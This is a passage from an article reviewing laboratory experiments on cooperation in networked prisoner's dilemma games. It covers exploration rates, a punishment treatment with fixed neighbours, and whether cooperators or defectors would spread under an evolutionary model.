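Much of the apparent mutation may not be random either. A player surrounded by cooperators may defect on purpose because that earns the most in the short run, and Grujić and colleagues think such deliberate changes explain at least part of the mutation. In the games of Rand and colleagues, cooperators explored about a third as often when conditions favoured cooperation, which suggests that they were judging their situation.

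Exploration could explain why cooperation failed on the large grid. Rand and colleagues calculate that when players have four neighbours, a mutation rate of 5.1% raises the threshold that b/c must exceed from 4 to 4.99. If the threshold keeps rising at the same pace, a mutation rate of about 9% would push it past 5.67, the b/c ratio in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' game.

### Punishment among fixed neighbours

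In lattice simulations, punishment can help cooperators defeat defectors because punishers form clusters. Li and colleagues tested whether punishment would add to the benefit of fixed neighbours. They recruited 225 people for 50-round games in three treatments. In the first, players met two new partners every round. In the second, they had two fixed neighbours. In the third, they also had fixed neighbours but could punish instead of cooperating or defecting. Punishing reduced the punisher's score by 1 point and the other player's by 4.

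| Treatment | Median cooperation | Median defection | Median payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | 4% | – | 0.62 |
| Fixed neighbours | 38% | 62% | 1.52 |
| Fixed neighbours with punishment | 37% | 52% | 0.58 |

Punishment did not raise cooperation, and it eliminated the gain in payoffs from having fixed neighbours. Players punished in a median of 7% of moves, mostly instead of defecting. Cooperators were less clustered when punishment was available, and cooperation was still falling slowly when the game ended. Li and colleagues conclude that being punished affects people psychologically in ways that models of rational responses miss.

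The experiment does not fully test the lattice models. In the models, punishers cooperate and also lose some of their payoff by fining others, while in the experiment a player had to give up cooperating for a round to punish. Each player also had only two neighbours. In *Is punishment as effective as we think?*, a Hokkaido University press page, the team warns against extrapolating far beyond the laboratory. One member suggests that in real life, dominant people can often punish without provoking retaliation.

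The result does fit the heuristic model, whose agents can only withhold cooperation. People with fixed neighbours also did better with that response alone.

### Which players would leave more copies?

In the heuristic model, earnings determine which rules spread. Players in these experiments did not reproduce, but their earnings were recorded, and on all three grids players who cooperated more earned less. The fitted lines in the 2014 comparison imply that someone who always cooperated would earn less than someone who never cooperated, by 50% to 64% of the average player's earnings. If the model's copying step followed such a game, defectors would leave more copies on average, though how many would depend on who their neighbours were.

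Grujić and colleagues found that defectors had only a slight advantage over the other types in the first run of their 2010 study and none in the second. They suggest that the types could coexist because nobody would gain much by switching.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, more cooperative players earned more when their neighbours were fixed and less when their partners changed. When Rand and colleagues made b/c larger than k, defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Selection on these players could therefore favour defection on the grids and cooperation on a network where each player has two neighbours, even though people brought similar habits to both.
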